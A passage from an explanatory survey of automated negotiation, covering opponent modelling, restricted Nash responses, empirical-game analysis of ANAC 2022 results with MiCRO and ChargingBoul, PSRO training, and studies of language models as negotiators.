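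3. Find the moment when the opponent's offers are likely to be most valuable, allowing for any loss of value over time.
4. Choose what to ask for at that moment, weighing a higher utility against a lower chance of acceptance.
5. Concede gradually towards that target, and revise the plan as new offers arrive.

For example, suppose the program predicts an offer of 0.6 halfway through the negotiation and 0.7 at the deadline. If an agreement's value falls at a constant rate and halves by the deadline, these offers are worth about 0.42 and 0.35, so the program should aim to agree halfway. If agreements keep their value, it should wait for the deadline. If it aims for the halfway point and the prediction of 0.6 has a standard deviation of 0.1, its best request is about 0.48. With a standard deviation of 0.02, the best request rises to about 0.56, because the program can request nearly all of the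 predicted offer without much risk of refusal.

Williams calls the resulting concession rate a best response because it maximizes the program's utility when the opponent's behaviour is fixed. But the predicted offers depend only on time, so an opponent that concedes only in return for concessions will not make them if the program holds out while waiting.

A cruder approach is to sort opponents into types. *ChargingBoul* (Shymanski, 2025) describes a program from the 2022 ANAC competition that does this after its first meeting with each opponent. It checks how late the opponent started making new offers and whether those offers improved. Against an opponent that conceded late, it concedes equally late the next time, then makes a larger concession near the deadline. Against a hard-liner, it makes no extra concession, even if the talks then fail.

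### Learning a response by trial and error

A designer can also run many versions of a program against a collection of opponents and keep the one that scores best. This approximates a best response to the whole collection, with each opponent weighted by how often it appears. The chosen version may do poorly against a particular opponent.

Renting and colleagues used this method on a program with 13 adjustable settings, such as how fast it concedes. Testing one combination of settings against all 20 training opponents in all 56 scenarios would have taken about 18.5 hours, because each negotiation could last a minute. They used SMAC, a configuration tool that predicts promising combinations from earlier results and drops poor ones after a few negotiations. In a tournament with 16 new opponents and 28 new scenarios, the chosen version averaged 0.795, which was 5.1% more than the next-best program's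 0.756. A version the researchers had tuned by hand scored 0.763 on the same test.

The winning settings make the program concede very late. When it chooses an offer, it gives about 96% of the weight to its own utility, and this share hardly falls until the last fifth of a second. It becomes more willing to accept incoming offers a few seconds before that. It still reached agreement in 92% of its negotiations, which suggests that most opponents conceded before the deadline.

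No single version is best against every opponent, so Renting, Hoos and Jonker (2022), in *Automated Configuration and Usage of Strategy Portfolios for Bargaining*, built a portfolio of versions. They configured each new version to improve on the existing ones where those did badly. A selector then chose a version for each negotiation, using features of the scenario and of the opponent's earlier behaviour. With three versions, the program won a similar tournament with a score of 0.788, ahead of the runner-up's 0.752. The best single version scored 0.742, and always choosing the best of the three would have scored 0.832, so the selector achieved about half of the possible improvement.

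Reinforcement learning is more flexible than adjusting a few settings, because the program learns from repeated trials which action to take in each situation. If the training opponents stay fixed, it learns to approximate a best response to them, but it may not do well against others. According to Shymanski, an agent that Renting and others trained this way in 2024 did well against a few simple opponents but seemed to struggle against many of the 2022 competitors. ChargingBoul averaged about 0.96 against it.

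*The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent using reinforcement learning to set its concession rate tied for first place in the main league. The other winner searched a tree of possible future deals, and both scored 0.399. For the second year running, the winners of the supply-chain league used market-specific rules instead of complex opponent models. Learned negotiation can also work against new opponents. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a trained language model scored 0.408 as a buyer against a seller it had not met in training, compared with 0.182 for GPT-5.4 in the same role.

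The training conditions can matter as much as the opponents. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) simulates a freight market in which carriers negotiate with shippers and a matching procedure then decides which deals go ahead. One reinforcement-learning carrier was trained only in isolated negotiations. Its match rate, the share of rounds in which it won a match, fell from 62% to 16% when shippers were scarce and it had to compete with other carriers for them. A second policy, trained against rivals, kept its match rate above 91% in every condition. But as a shipper, it earned less than all eight competing programs in two of the three market conditions, because some of its inputs had different values in use than in training.

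### The cost of a wrong model

The plan to propose 0.7 and then 0.4 depends on the opponent accepting 0.7 with probability 0.5. If the true probability is 0.1, the plan earns

0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.36 = 0.394

instead of the expected 0.53. Proposing 1.0 and then 0.4 would have earned 0.488, so the agent's regret is 0.094. Smaller errors may cost nothing. Among plans that do not repeat an offer, the original one remains the best as long as the true probability is between about 0.38 and 0.73. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) makes the same point more generally: a best response to a slightly inaccurate model does only slightly worse than a best response to the real opponent.

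An agent that is unsure of its estimate can include that uncertainty in the calculation. Suppose it thinks the probability that the opponent will accept 0.7 is either 0.5 or 0.1. Starting with 1.0 earns 0.488 in both cases, which is 0.042 less than the original plan if the probability is 0.5 but 0.094 more if it is 0.1. The agent should therefore start with 1.0 if it thinks the lower figure is more than about 31% likely to be correct.

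This works only for errors that the agent has thought of. Michael Johanson and other poker researchers introduced a more general remedy, the restricted Nash response, in 2007. As *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) defines it, the player assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays a best response to the player's own strategy, and then chooses a best response to that mixture. The result is an ordinary best response to the model when p is 1 and an equilibrium strategy when p is 0.

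In Paper-Scissors-Rock, the restricted response changes in steps as p increases. Suppose a model predicts that the opponent always plays Rock. If p is below 1/3, the restricted response mixes all three actions equally. If p is between 1/3 and 2/3, it plays Paper two thirds of the time and Rock one third. If p is above 2/3, it always plays Paper.

| Strategy | Payoff if the opponent always plays Rock | Payoff against the worst opponent |
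|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 1 | 1 |
| Paper 2/3, Rock 1/3 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| Toss a coin between Paper and equal thirds | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Always Paper | 2 | 0 |

The restricted response does better than the coin toss in both columns. It never plays Scissors, which loses to Rock, and it sometimes plays Rock, which protects it against an opponent that switches to Scissors. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) also finds that, in larger games, restricted responses significantly outperform simple mixtures of a best response and an equilibrium strategy.

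An agent can become much less exploitable by giving up part of the gain from a best response. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, measured this in Leduc hold'em, a small version of poker. Against one opponent, a restricted response with p = 0.5 kept 46% of the gain from a full best response and had 6% of the full response's exploitability, the extra amount an ideal opponent could win from a strategy. Their method starts with an equilibrium strategy and departs from it only when the opponent's observed behaviour differs reliably from equilibrium play. It calculates the worst-case loss of each new strategy before using it, and discards any whose loss exceeds a set limit. A mistaken model of the opponent can therefore reduce the agent's winnings, but cannot push its expected loss beyond that limit.

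These guarantees do not carry over directly to negotiation, because they rely on the payoff that an equilibrium strategy secures in a zero-sum game. In a negotiation, the worst possible opponent rejects everything and proposes nothing acceptable. Against that opponent, any plan that avoids deals worse than the agent's reservation value earns that value, so comparing worst cases does not help the agent choose. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) suggests a better comparison for such games. In this comparison, each opponent follows the model with some probability and otherwise acts in its own interest, which need not mean doing as much harm as possible.

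In the three-offer example, suppose the opponent prefers offers that are worth less to the agent, but would rather accept 0.7 than have no deal. The opponent will wait for 0.4 if it knows that the agent will propose 0.7 and then 0.4, but will accept 0.7 if it knows that the agent will propose 0.7 twice. Against the original model, if the opponent decides independently each time, proposing 0.7 twice earns 0.525, only 0.005 less than conceding to 0.4. The agent should therefore propose 0.7 twice unless it is more than about 98% sure that the opponent follows the model and cannot anticipate the plan.

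### Opponents that adapt

The best response to an opponent that will never concede is to accept its terms if they are better than no deal, so a stubborn program can do well against an adaptive one. Williams built a simple agent, IAMcrazyHaggler, to test this strategy. The 2010 version made random offers worth more than 0.95 to itself and accepted only offers above 0.90, or slightly less if agreements lost value over time. It often failed to reach a deal. The 2011 version lowered these thresholds to 0.70 and 0.65. It usually reached agreement, but on much worse terms than many of the more sophisticated programs obtained.

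Williams gave his adaptive agents a minimum target, initially 0.5, to protect them from such opponents. This departs from best response, because if the reservation value is 0 and the opponent will never offer more than 0.45, the agent would do better to take 0.45. ChargingBoul can also lose utility by refusing to make extra concessions to hard-liners. Shymanski justifies the refusal by arguing that failed talks hurt a hard-liner more than they hurt ChargingBoul over a whole tournament. That supports refusing if the aim is to finish ahead of the hard-liner, but not if it is to get the most from each negotiation.

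Adaptation also undermines the estimates. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) points out that a model based on counts of an opponent's past actions assumes the opponent draws each action independently from the same probabilities. An opponent that knows about the model can play one way at first and then exploit the response.

The 2026 ANAC league rewarded this kind of deception. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026) illustrates it with Anna and Bart, who are dividing a basket of fruit. Anna likes cherries best and bananas least, while Bart likes bananas best. Anna pretends to love bananas too, then offers to give them up in return for all the apples and cherries. Bart thinks Anna has made a sacrifice, but she has kept her two favourite fruits. Each pair of agents in the league shared an extra point according to how accurately each had estimated the other's preferences. If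 one agent's estimate scored 0.9 and the other's 0.6, they received 0.6 and 0.4 of the point. An agent could therefore gain either by estimating its opponent's preferences accurately or by hiding its own.

When two programs each predict the other's concessions, both predictions can be wrong even if neither program is designed to deceive. Suppose each uses Williams's method and agreements keep their value until the deadline. Each program plans to wait, detects that the other is conceding slowly, and lowers its forecast of the other's final offer. It then plans a larger concession near the end, so both forecasts turn out too pessimistic. Both forecasts can be accurate and both responses optimal only if the programs' strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

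## Choosing between negotiating programs from a table of results

A best response to one opponent is of limited use to a team that will meet many opponents and can enter only one program. Such a team can treat each available program as a single action in an empirical game, which is a normal-form game whose payoffs are average results from running the programs against each other. Let U(a, b) be the average utility that program a gets against program b. If every pair of programs plays both sides of every scenario, one table of these values gives both players' payoffs.

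Competitions usually rank programs by tournament score, which is the average of a row of this table. With K programs, including a copy of a itself, program a's score is

T(a) = [U(a, b_1) + … + U(a, b_K)] / K

This is also a's expected utility against an opponent that is equally likely to be any of the K programs. The tournament winner is therefore the best response to a uniformly random opponent. If the organisers leave out matches between copies of the same program, this is only approximately true, because each program then faces a slightly different set of opponents.

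An opponent who has seen the results is unlikely to choose a program at random. If every team entered the program with the highest tournament score, any one team might gain by switching to a program that scored much lower overall but does better against the winner.

### Results from the 2022 competition

The main ANAC league of 2022 produced a table of results for 19 negotiating programs. The programs negotiated over randomly generated scenarios, most with between 200 and 10,000 possible offers. Each session had a 60-second deadline, and both sides got 0 if they failed to agree. Each pair of programs met 50 times in a row, and programs could save what they learned from one meeting to the next.

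Renting (2025), in *Learning in automated negotiation*, reran this tournament on a larger scale and added matches between copies of the same program. Each average comes from 2,500 sessions. Here are the results for four of the programs, with the row program's utility in each cell:

| | ChargingBoul | SuperAgent | MiCRO | ProcrastinAgent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ChargingBoul** | 0.809 | 0.684 | 0.764 | 0.490 | 0.687 |
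| **SuperAgent** | 0.816 | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.547 | 0.684 |
| **MiCRO** | 0.822 | 0.657 | 0.820 | 0.104 | 0.601 |
| **ProcrastinAgent** | 0.683 | 0.688 | 0.085 | 0.377 | 0.458 |

ChargingBoul has the highest average, both here and among all 19 programs. But MiCRO does slightly better against ChargingBoul than ChargingBoul does against itself. MiCRO and SuperAgent are each the best response to themselves, so the table has two pure equilibria, one in which both teams send MiCRO and one in which both send SuperAgent. Renting found that these are also the only pure equilibria of the full table. Both teams do better when both send MiCRO, since each gets 0.820 instead of 0.767.

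MiCRO came ninth in the official competition. In Renting's rerun, which included a corrected version of one of the other programs, it came tenth, with an average of 0.640 to ChargingBoul's 0.739. MiCRO does well against most of the strong programs but loses a lot against some of the weak ones. It averaged 0.104 against ProcrastinAgent, so most of their negotiations must have failed.

### Sequential elimination

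A tournament score gives weak programs as much weight as strong ones, although teams that have seen the results will probably stop using the weak ones. Sequential elimination accounts for this by removing the program with the lowest average, recalculating the other averages without it, and repeating until one program is left.

In the four-program table, ProcrastinAgent is eliminated first. Without it, the averages are 0.766 for MiCRO, 0.752 for ChargingBoul and 0.730 for SuperAgent, so MiCRO moves from third place to first. SuperAgent is eliminated next, and MiCRO then beats ChargingBoul by 0.821 to 0.787.

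MiCRO is also the last program left if we start with all 19. It is still only seventh when ten programs remain. Removing ProcrastinAgent moves it up to fourth of nine, and it takes the lead when five are left.

Because the procedure removes programs with low averages, it can discard a best response to a program that survives. SmartAgent has the lowest average of the 19 and is removed first, yet it is the best response to DreamTeam109Agent, which reaches the last four. Sequential elimination can even discard the better of two equilibria. In the earlier game, in which two programs each reveal or hide their priorities, revealing averages 4.5 and hiding averages 7.5. Elimination therefore removes revealing, although both programs get 9 if they both reveal and only 7 if they both hide.

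Repeatedly deleting strictly dominated programs avoids this, because no equilibrium uses a strictly dominated program. In the four-program table, SuperAgent strictly dominates ProcrastinAgent. After ProcrastinAgent is deleted, a mixture of 25% SuperAgent and 75% MiCRO earns more than ChargingBoul against each remaining program, so ChargingBoul is deleted too. This leaves SuperAgent and MiCRO, the programs in the two equilibria. The procedure therefore deletes the tournament winner, ChargingBoul, and keeps SuperAgent, whereas sequential elimination removes SuperAgent first. But against SuperAgent, the mixture beats ChargingBoul by only 0.0005, which is less than the standard errors of the averages being compared (0.005 or more).

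### How MiCRO negotiates

De Jonge introduced MiCRO in *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains* (2022). The name stands for "Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers". The program does not model its opponent and has no settings to adjust. It needs only a ranking of the possible offers, from best to worst for itself, and follows these rules on each turn:

1. Count the different offers it has made so far, m, and the different offers it has received, n.
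2. If m is at most n, take the next offer on the list as its limit. Otherwise, keep the last new offer it made as its limit.
3. Accept the opponent's latest offer if it is at least as good as both the limit and the reservation value.
4. If it does not accept and m is at most n, propose the next offer on the list, unless that offer is worth less than the reservation value.
5. In all other cases, repeat one of its earlier offers, chosen at random.

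Suppose both sides use MiCRO in the oven negotiation and the buyer moves first. The numbers in brackets are each side's utility from its own proposal.

| Round | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €8,000, one week (10) | €10,000, four weeks (10) |
| 2 | €9,000, one week (7) | €10,000, one week (8) |
| 3 | €8,000, four weeks (6) | €9,000, four weeks (6) |
| 4 | €10,000, one week (4) | accepts (8) |

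The seller accepts in round 4 because its own next offer would be worth only 4 to it. If the seller had moved first, the same rules would have led to €9,000 with delivery in one week. Both deals are Pareto-optimal, and Renting notes that two MiCRO programs always reach a Pareto-optimal agreement. This assumes they have time to work far enough down their lists and that an acceptable deal exists.

MiCRO is hard to exploit because it never gets more than one new offer ahead of its opponent. An opponent that works down its own ranking must concede about as many places as it wants MiCRO to concede. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025) cites a formal proof that MiCRO is optimal among what de Jonge calls "consistent" strategies, under conditions that typically hold in ANAC. *MiCRO Agent 2022* (de Jonge, 2022), a note that accompanied the competition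 entry, also limits the claim to certain types of domain and to opponents that meet mild assumptions.

The oven negotiation shows why the type of domain matters. In round 4 the buyer could repeat its offer of €9,000 and one week instead of conceding. Each side would then have made three different offers, so MiCRO's rules would require the seller to move down its list. The next offer on that list is €9,000 and one week, so the seller would accept the buyer's offer. The buyer would get 7 instead of 4, so MiCRO is not a best response to itself here. Moving one extra step down the list usually loses little utility when there are thousands of possible offers, but here there are only six, and the seller loses half its utility.

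Some restriction on opponents is also necessary, because MiCRO counts new offers without checking whether they are real concessions. Suppose the list also included several offers worth 1 to each side, such as damaged ovens. The buyer could propose these one after another. The seller would reject each one but make a new offer in return, until it offered €9,000 with quick delivery. The buyer would then have the best deal that this seller will accept, without conceding anything.

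De Jonge also writes that MiCRO cannot exploit weaker opponents. It treats a program that would give in to pressure the same as any other. If an opponent makes few new offers until shortly before the deadline, MiCRO has no time to work down its own list.

### How secure are the equilibria?

Researchers had used empirical games to study the competition long before MiCRO. In *Evaluating practical negotiating agents*, Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues (2013) analysed ANAC 2011, in which eight of the 18 entrants reached the final. They repeated the final's 448 sessions 30 times to get more reliable averages. They then looked for pure equilibria and, where there were none, for best-reply cycles, groups of profiles that teams would never leave by switching to better programs. Some programs did well in the tournament only because they exploited weaker opponents, and did worse against the top programs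 or copies of themselves. The most adaptive programs were robust against different opponents but did not necessarily win.

Baarslag and colleagues also recommended measuring an equilibrium's basin of attraction, meaning the set of starting points from which repeated switching leads to it. MiCRO looks weaker by this measure in 2022. Suppose one team starts with some program and the two teams then take turns switching to the best response to the other's current program. They end up with SuperAgent from 14 of the 19 possible starting programs and with MiCRO from only five, although both teams would prefer MiCRO.

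Even the five depend on a very small difference. Against ChargingBoul, MiCRO averages 0.822 (standard error 0.004) and SuperAgent averages 0.816 (standard error 0.005). If SuperAgent were really the better response to ChargingBoul, teams would reach MiCRO only by starting with it.

The evidence for the two pure equilibria is much stronger. Renting tested whether any of the other 18 programs might really earn at least as much against MiCRO as MiCRO does against itself. The largest of the 18 p-values was 4 × 10⁻³⁴. For SuperAgent, the largest was 0.0006, which is still only about 0.01 after multiplying by 18 to allow for the number of comparisons.

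Renting also found 21 mixed equilibria, all with lower payoffs than either pure one. The best of them uses SuperAgent with probability 66% and MiCRO with probability 34%. If p is the probability of SuperAgent, the two programs earn the same when

0.767p + 0.607(1 − p) = 0.657p + 0.820(1 − p)

which gives p ≈ 0.66 and a payoff of 0.712. ChargingBoul would earn 0.711 against the same mixture. If its true average were only slightly higher, this would not be an equilibrium at all, and the sampling error is too large to rule that out. For a team choosing a program, however, it matters little, because both pure equilibria pay more.

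Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues extended MiCRO to negotiations between three parties. Their version makes a new offer only if each opponent has proposed or accepted at least as many different offers as it has. They decided against comparing it only with the opponent that had made the most offers, because two MiCRO programs could then keep conceding to each other while a stubborn third party waited. They count acceptances because otherwise the talks could stall, with one party repeatedly accepting an old offer, another repeatedly rejecting it, and nobody proposing anything new.

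They tested this version against the winners of the 2015, 2017 and 2018 competitions, in ten scenarios from 2015. They ran all 20 combinations of three programs, including those that used the same program more than once, and rotated the programs through the roles.

| Program | Average utility | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| MiCRO | 0.814 | 92.6% |
| AgreeableAgent2018 | 0.805 | 98.3% |
| PonPoko | 0.796 | 89.6% |
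| Atlas3 | 0.758 | 99.0% |

This game also has two pure equilibria. If all three parties use MiCRO, each averages 0.837, and a party that switched to the best alternative would average only 0.759. If all three use PonPoko, each averages 0.746, but a party that switched to MiCRO would lose only 0.0025. A combination of one MiCRO, one PonPoko and one AgreeableAgent2018 is almost an equilibrium, since only the party using PonPoko would gain by switching, and it would gain just 0.0009 by changing to MiCRO.

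Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues do not report standard errors for individual combinations. The standard errors for the overall averages are between 0.003 and 0.004, and those for individual combinations are probably larger because each combination was tested in fewer sessions. The data therefore support the MiCRO equilibrium, but they cannot establish that the PonPoko combination is an equilibrium or that the combination of three different programs is not one.

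### Dependence on the scenarios

In a 2022 paper, De Jonge reported that MiCRO outperformed the strongest entrants from four earlier competitions. De Jonge did not introduce the program to recommend it to companies, and concluded that researchers should stop using the scenarios from those competitions because a program this simple should not be able to win in them.

Renting examined whether the random scenarios of 2022 had the same fault. For each one, Renting compared the total utility of the deal that two MiCRO programs would reach with the highest total available. The totals were equal in about a third of the scenarios and differed by at most 0.025 in about half. This helps explain MiCRO's high score against itself. Nobody yet knows why randomly generated scenarios favour it so much, or whether real negotiations do. A company whose negotiations have a different structure would need to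 measure the results for its own table.

The averages also depend on the competition's rules about memory. DreamTeam109Agent came third when programs could store what they had learned about each opponent, but 17th when Renting erased the stored data after every session. A buyer that meets each supplier only once should therefore use results from the tournament without memory.

### Which opponents to expect

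A tournament ranking depends heavily on which programs enter. Renting calculated the results for all 524,268 possible groups of two or more of the 19 programs. Every program came first in some of these groups, but none in more than about 34% of them. Adding copies of a program can also change the winner. With seven more copies of ProcrastinAgent, SuperAgent would have had a higher average than ChargingBoul.

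Extra copies do not affect the two pure equilibria, because they give nobody a new way to gain by switching programs. But a new program would end the MiCRO equilibrium if it averaged more than 0.820 against MiCRO. A program might do this by making worthless offers to get MiCRO to concede. An equilibrium of an empirical game therefore holds only against the programs in the table.

The equilibrium analysis also assumes that both teams know the table and choose rationally. Renting accepts that this may be unrealistic, but considers it equally unrealistic to assume that every program is as likely to appear as any other. A team can choose a position between the two. Suppose it thinks that its opponent has studied the results and will send MiCRO with probability w, and otherwise is equally likely to send any of the 19 programs. The expected payoffs are then

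- ChargingBoul: 0.743(1 − w) + 0.764w
- MiCRO: 0.649(1 − w) + 0.820w

ChargingBoul is the best choice if w is below about 0.63, and MiCRO is best if w is higher. Choosing MiCRO is therefore justified only with considerable confidence that the opponent will choose it too. That confidence might be reasonable in a competition whose entrants have all read the same analysis, but it is much less so for a bakery that knows only that its supplier bought some negotiating program a few years ago.

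### Training new programs against the table

Instead of choosing an existing program, a team can train a new one to exploit the programs it expects to meet, and its rivals can do the same. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method that Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, automates this process. It starts with a small table of programs and computes an equilibrium. It then uses reinforcement learning to train a new program against opponents drawn from the equilibrium mixture. PSRO adds the new program to the table as another row and column, then repeats these steps until training no longer produces a program that earns more than the equilibrium payoff.

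The 2022 results can illustrate the procedure if we pick each best response from the 19 existing programs instead of training a new one. Suppose the table starts with only ChargingBoul. The best response to it is MiCRO. Against both ChargingBoul and MiCRO, MiCRO earns more than ChargingBoul does, so both players use MiCRO in the new equilibrium. The best response to MiCRO is also MiCRO, so the process stops.

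Now suppose the process starts with AgentFish, an accommodating program that reached agreement in 99.7% of its sessions. ProcrastinAgent earns a perfect 1.000 against AgentFish, so the process adds it to the table. In the symmetric equilibrium of these two programs, each player uses ProcrastinAgent with probability 95%, because AgentFish does slightly better against ProcrastinAgent than ProcrastinAgent does against itself. The best response to this mixture is SuperAgent, and once it is added, the only equilibrium is for both players to use it. SuperAgent is also the best response to itself, so the process stops at the worse of the two pure equilibria without trying MiCRO.

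The process stops at an equilibrium of the full game only if training would have found any better response that existed, and reinforcement learning cannot guarantee that. As the table grows, filling it in also takes a lot of computation, especially with more than two parties. Nineteen programs can form 190 pairs but 1,330 groups of three, counting those that include copies of the same program.

In 2023 Zun Li, Lanctot and colleagues applied PSRO to Deal or No Deal, a game in which two players divide a small collection of books, hats and balls without knowing how much the other values each item. They gave the programs a search procedure that looks ahead through possible continuations of the talks, and they used the Nash bargaining solution to choose which mixture of programs to train against. This favours mixtures that are good for both sides over whichever equilibrium the method finds first.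 They then had people negotiate with the programs and with each other. Although they had trained only against other programs, the best programs achieved about the same total utility with human partners as people achieved with each other.

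## Language models as negotiators

MiCRO and ChargingBoul follow rules that their designers wrote for negotiating. A large language model, a program trained to continue text, can negotiate when given only a description of the task and of what its user wants. Some models already shop, sell and haggle on people's behalf. Their general training does not guarantee that they will choose best responses, so researchers have to test whether they do. Users on both sides also have to decide which model to send.

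### Do language models choose best responses?

The simplest test is a game in which one action is a best response whatever the others do. In a second-price auction, each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidding exactly what the item is worth to the bidder is a best response whatever the others bid. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran 30 trials of such an auction with each of two language models. One model bid its exact value in every trial, and the other did so in 3.3% of them.

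The second model's bids were usually close to its true value, so its mistakes were smaller than this figure suggests. A bidder that values an item at €100 and bids €98 has regret only if the highest rival bid falls between those amounts, and then the regret is at most €2. With both models, the item always went to the bidder that valued it most.

*Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) tested ten freely downloadable models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on five games. Each pair of models played a single-round version of each game 300 times. One game was Cournot duopoly, in which two firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose the price is 12 minus total output and production costs nothing. If each firm produces 3 units, each earns 18, which gives them the highest possible combined profit. But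 the best response to 3 units is 4.5, which earns 20.25 and leaves the rival with 13.5.

In a single round, a firm that holds back gets nothing in return. Most models from the Granite and Mistral families held back anyway, while the Llama and Qwen models competed. On a scale from 0 to 100, average payoffs ranged from 7.8 for Granite 4.1 8B (8 billion parameters) to 48.9 for Llama 3.3 70B (70 billion). Related models could also behave very differently. In Chicken, Granite 4.1 8B went straight in 96% of rounds, while the 3B and 30B versions always swerved.

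Negotiation provides another clear test, because accepting a deal that is worse than no deal is never a best response. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had models bargain over the prices of 600 items. The buyer was given only the most it could pay, and the seller only the least it could accept. For 200 of the items, the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so any deal would leave at least one side worse off than no deal.

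As a seller, GPT-4.1 accepted a price below its limit for 23 of the 200 items when the buyer was o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, even though the instructions explicitly prohibited such losses. It never did so with the other four buyers. Gemini-2.5-Flash made the same mistake for 19 items, again only against o3. An error rate measured against mild opponents can therefore greatly underestimate the error rate against a more forceful one.

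A best response should also change with the situation. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four language models with human negotiators. The humans adapted smoothly to their circumstances, but the models took positions at the extremes of the possible range regardless of how much bargaining power they had.

*PieArena* (2026), which draws on 167 human sessions at a business school and more than 25,000 negotiations between models, reports that the best language models negotiate at the level of MBA students. The models' regret may still be large, because business students may also fall well short of a best response.

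GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini-2.5-Flash all date from 2025, and newer models have overtaken them. The error rates above show that capable models can make these mistakes, but they don't show how often the best current models make them.

### Which of five models to send

Bergemann and colleagues also ran their experiment as a tournament, so its results can serve as an empirical game. Each of five models bought from and sold to every model, including itself, which gave 25 pairings. Each pairing negotiated over 600 items, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. The seller posted a price first, and talks lasted at most ten rounds. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (December 2026) describes a study of five leading models without naming the models or the winner. The description matches Bergemann and colleagues' study, whose lead author is at Yale.

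For the 400 items on which a worthwhile deal was possible, the researchers calculated how the two sides divided the surplus, which is the difference between their limits. If the seller's limit is €60, the buyer's is €100 and they agree on €90, the seller gets 75% of the surplus and the buyer 25%. These are the average shares when the talks succeeded:

| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller | Average of both roles |
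|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% | 62.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% | 42.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% | 41.0% |

Individual pairings varied more widely. The highest share for any buyer was 61.8%, for o3 against DeepSeek-V3, and the lowest was 11.6%, for Gemini-2.5-Flash against o3. The buyer got 48.5% and the seller 51.5% when DeepSeek-V3 faced a copy of itself, but the buyer's share fell to 32.3% when o3 faced a copy of itself. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its limit, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and it then conceded faster than any of them. It also had the highest agreement rate as both buyer and seller.

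If each side is equally likely to buy or sell, GPT-4.1 is not a best response to itself. A model facing its own copy averages 50% of the surplus, because the buyer's and seller's shares add up to 100%. GPT-4.1 averages 45.9% over all opponents, including its copy, so those opponents average 54.1% against it. Since the copy gets 50%, at least one other model must get more than 50%. The same argument applies to DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, and it still holds if failed talks count as zero.

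That leaves o3 and Gemini-2.5-Pro. Ignoring failed talks, a model averages half the surplus against a copy of itself. If one of these two models gets more than half against the other, it is a better response to the other than the other's own copy is, so at most one of them can be a best response to itself unless they tie. o3 is the more likely candidate, since the other four models average only about 35% against it. That average doesn't prove it, because Gemini-2.5-Pro could be doing much better against o3 than the other three do.

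A bakery only buys ovens, so the buyer's results are the relevant ones. Against a seller that uses o3, a buyer gets 32.3% of the surplus with o3 and an average of 20.7% with the other four models. Against a buyer that uses o3, a seller gets 67.7% with o3 and an average of 49.1% with the others. So both sides have good reason to use o3, although the buyer then gets less than a third of the surplus.

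Anthropic's *Project Deal* found a similar advantage in a market where AI agents traded on people's behalf. In two of its four versions, each participant had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, or the less powerful Haiku 4.5. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, among items that sold in at least two versions, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less; the median price was only $12.

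If a stronger model mainly shifts the price, choosing a model can become a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the stronger model gains its user about $2.50 per deal at the other side's expense and costs $1 more to run. Each side's best response is then to use the stronger model, whichever model the other side uses. But if both use it, the price advantages cancel out, and each is $1 worse off than if both had used the weaker model.

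The advantages need not cancel completely when the parties negotiate over more than price. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, which covers more than 30 models and 5,000 games, found that more capable agents both increase the total gains and take more from weaker opponents.

Simple programs can also expose weaknesses in language models. Researchers built an empirical game from nine language-model variants, a program trained by reinforcement learning and some rule-based programs, and compared them by regret. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o were the hardest to exploit, while a rigid, tough strategy did well against the Gemini and Claude models. Those models, too, now have stronger successors.

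### When running costs count

In Mammadli and colleagues' study, a user's action is the choice of a model, and the payoff includes the cost of running it:

g = (v + λ(1 − c)) / (1 + λ)

Here v is the payoff from the game and c is the running cost, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The weight λ determines how much the cost matters, and the researchers set it to 1. In Cournot duopoly, this reverses the order of the two best-paid Llama models:

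| Model | Payoff v | Cost c | Net gain g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.489 | 0.175 | 0.657 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.404 | 0.009 | 0.698 |

The smaller model has the higher net gain whenever λ is above about 0.51. In the other four games, the smallest Granite model had the highest net gain.

A model's running cost lowers its whole row of the payoff matrix by roughly the same amount, whichever model the opponent sends. The cost can therefore change a user's best response without changing the opponent's payoffs. But the result depends heavily on λ, the weight given to running cost. Setting λ to 1 gives the difference between the cheapest and most expensive models the same weight as the difference between the worst and best outcomes of the game. That may be reasonable for thousands of tiny transactions, but a few cents of computing should hardly matter when negotiating over a €9,000 oven.

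The researchers also tested methods for learning which model to send when the opponent's model is unknown. One was Thompson sampling, which keeps a probability distribution over each model's net gain, draws a random value from each distribution, and sends the model with the highest draw. In Cournot duopoly it averaged 0.477 against fixed opponents. A user who knew the opponent's model and looked up the best reply in the table would have averaged 0.807. Thompson sampling did better than the more complicated methods but worse than always sending Llama 3.1 8B.

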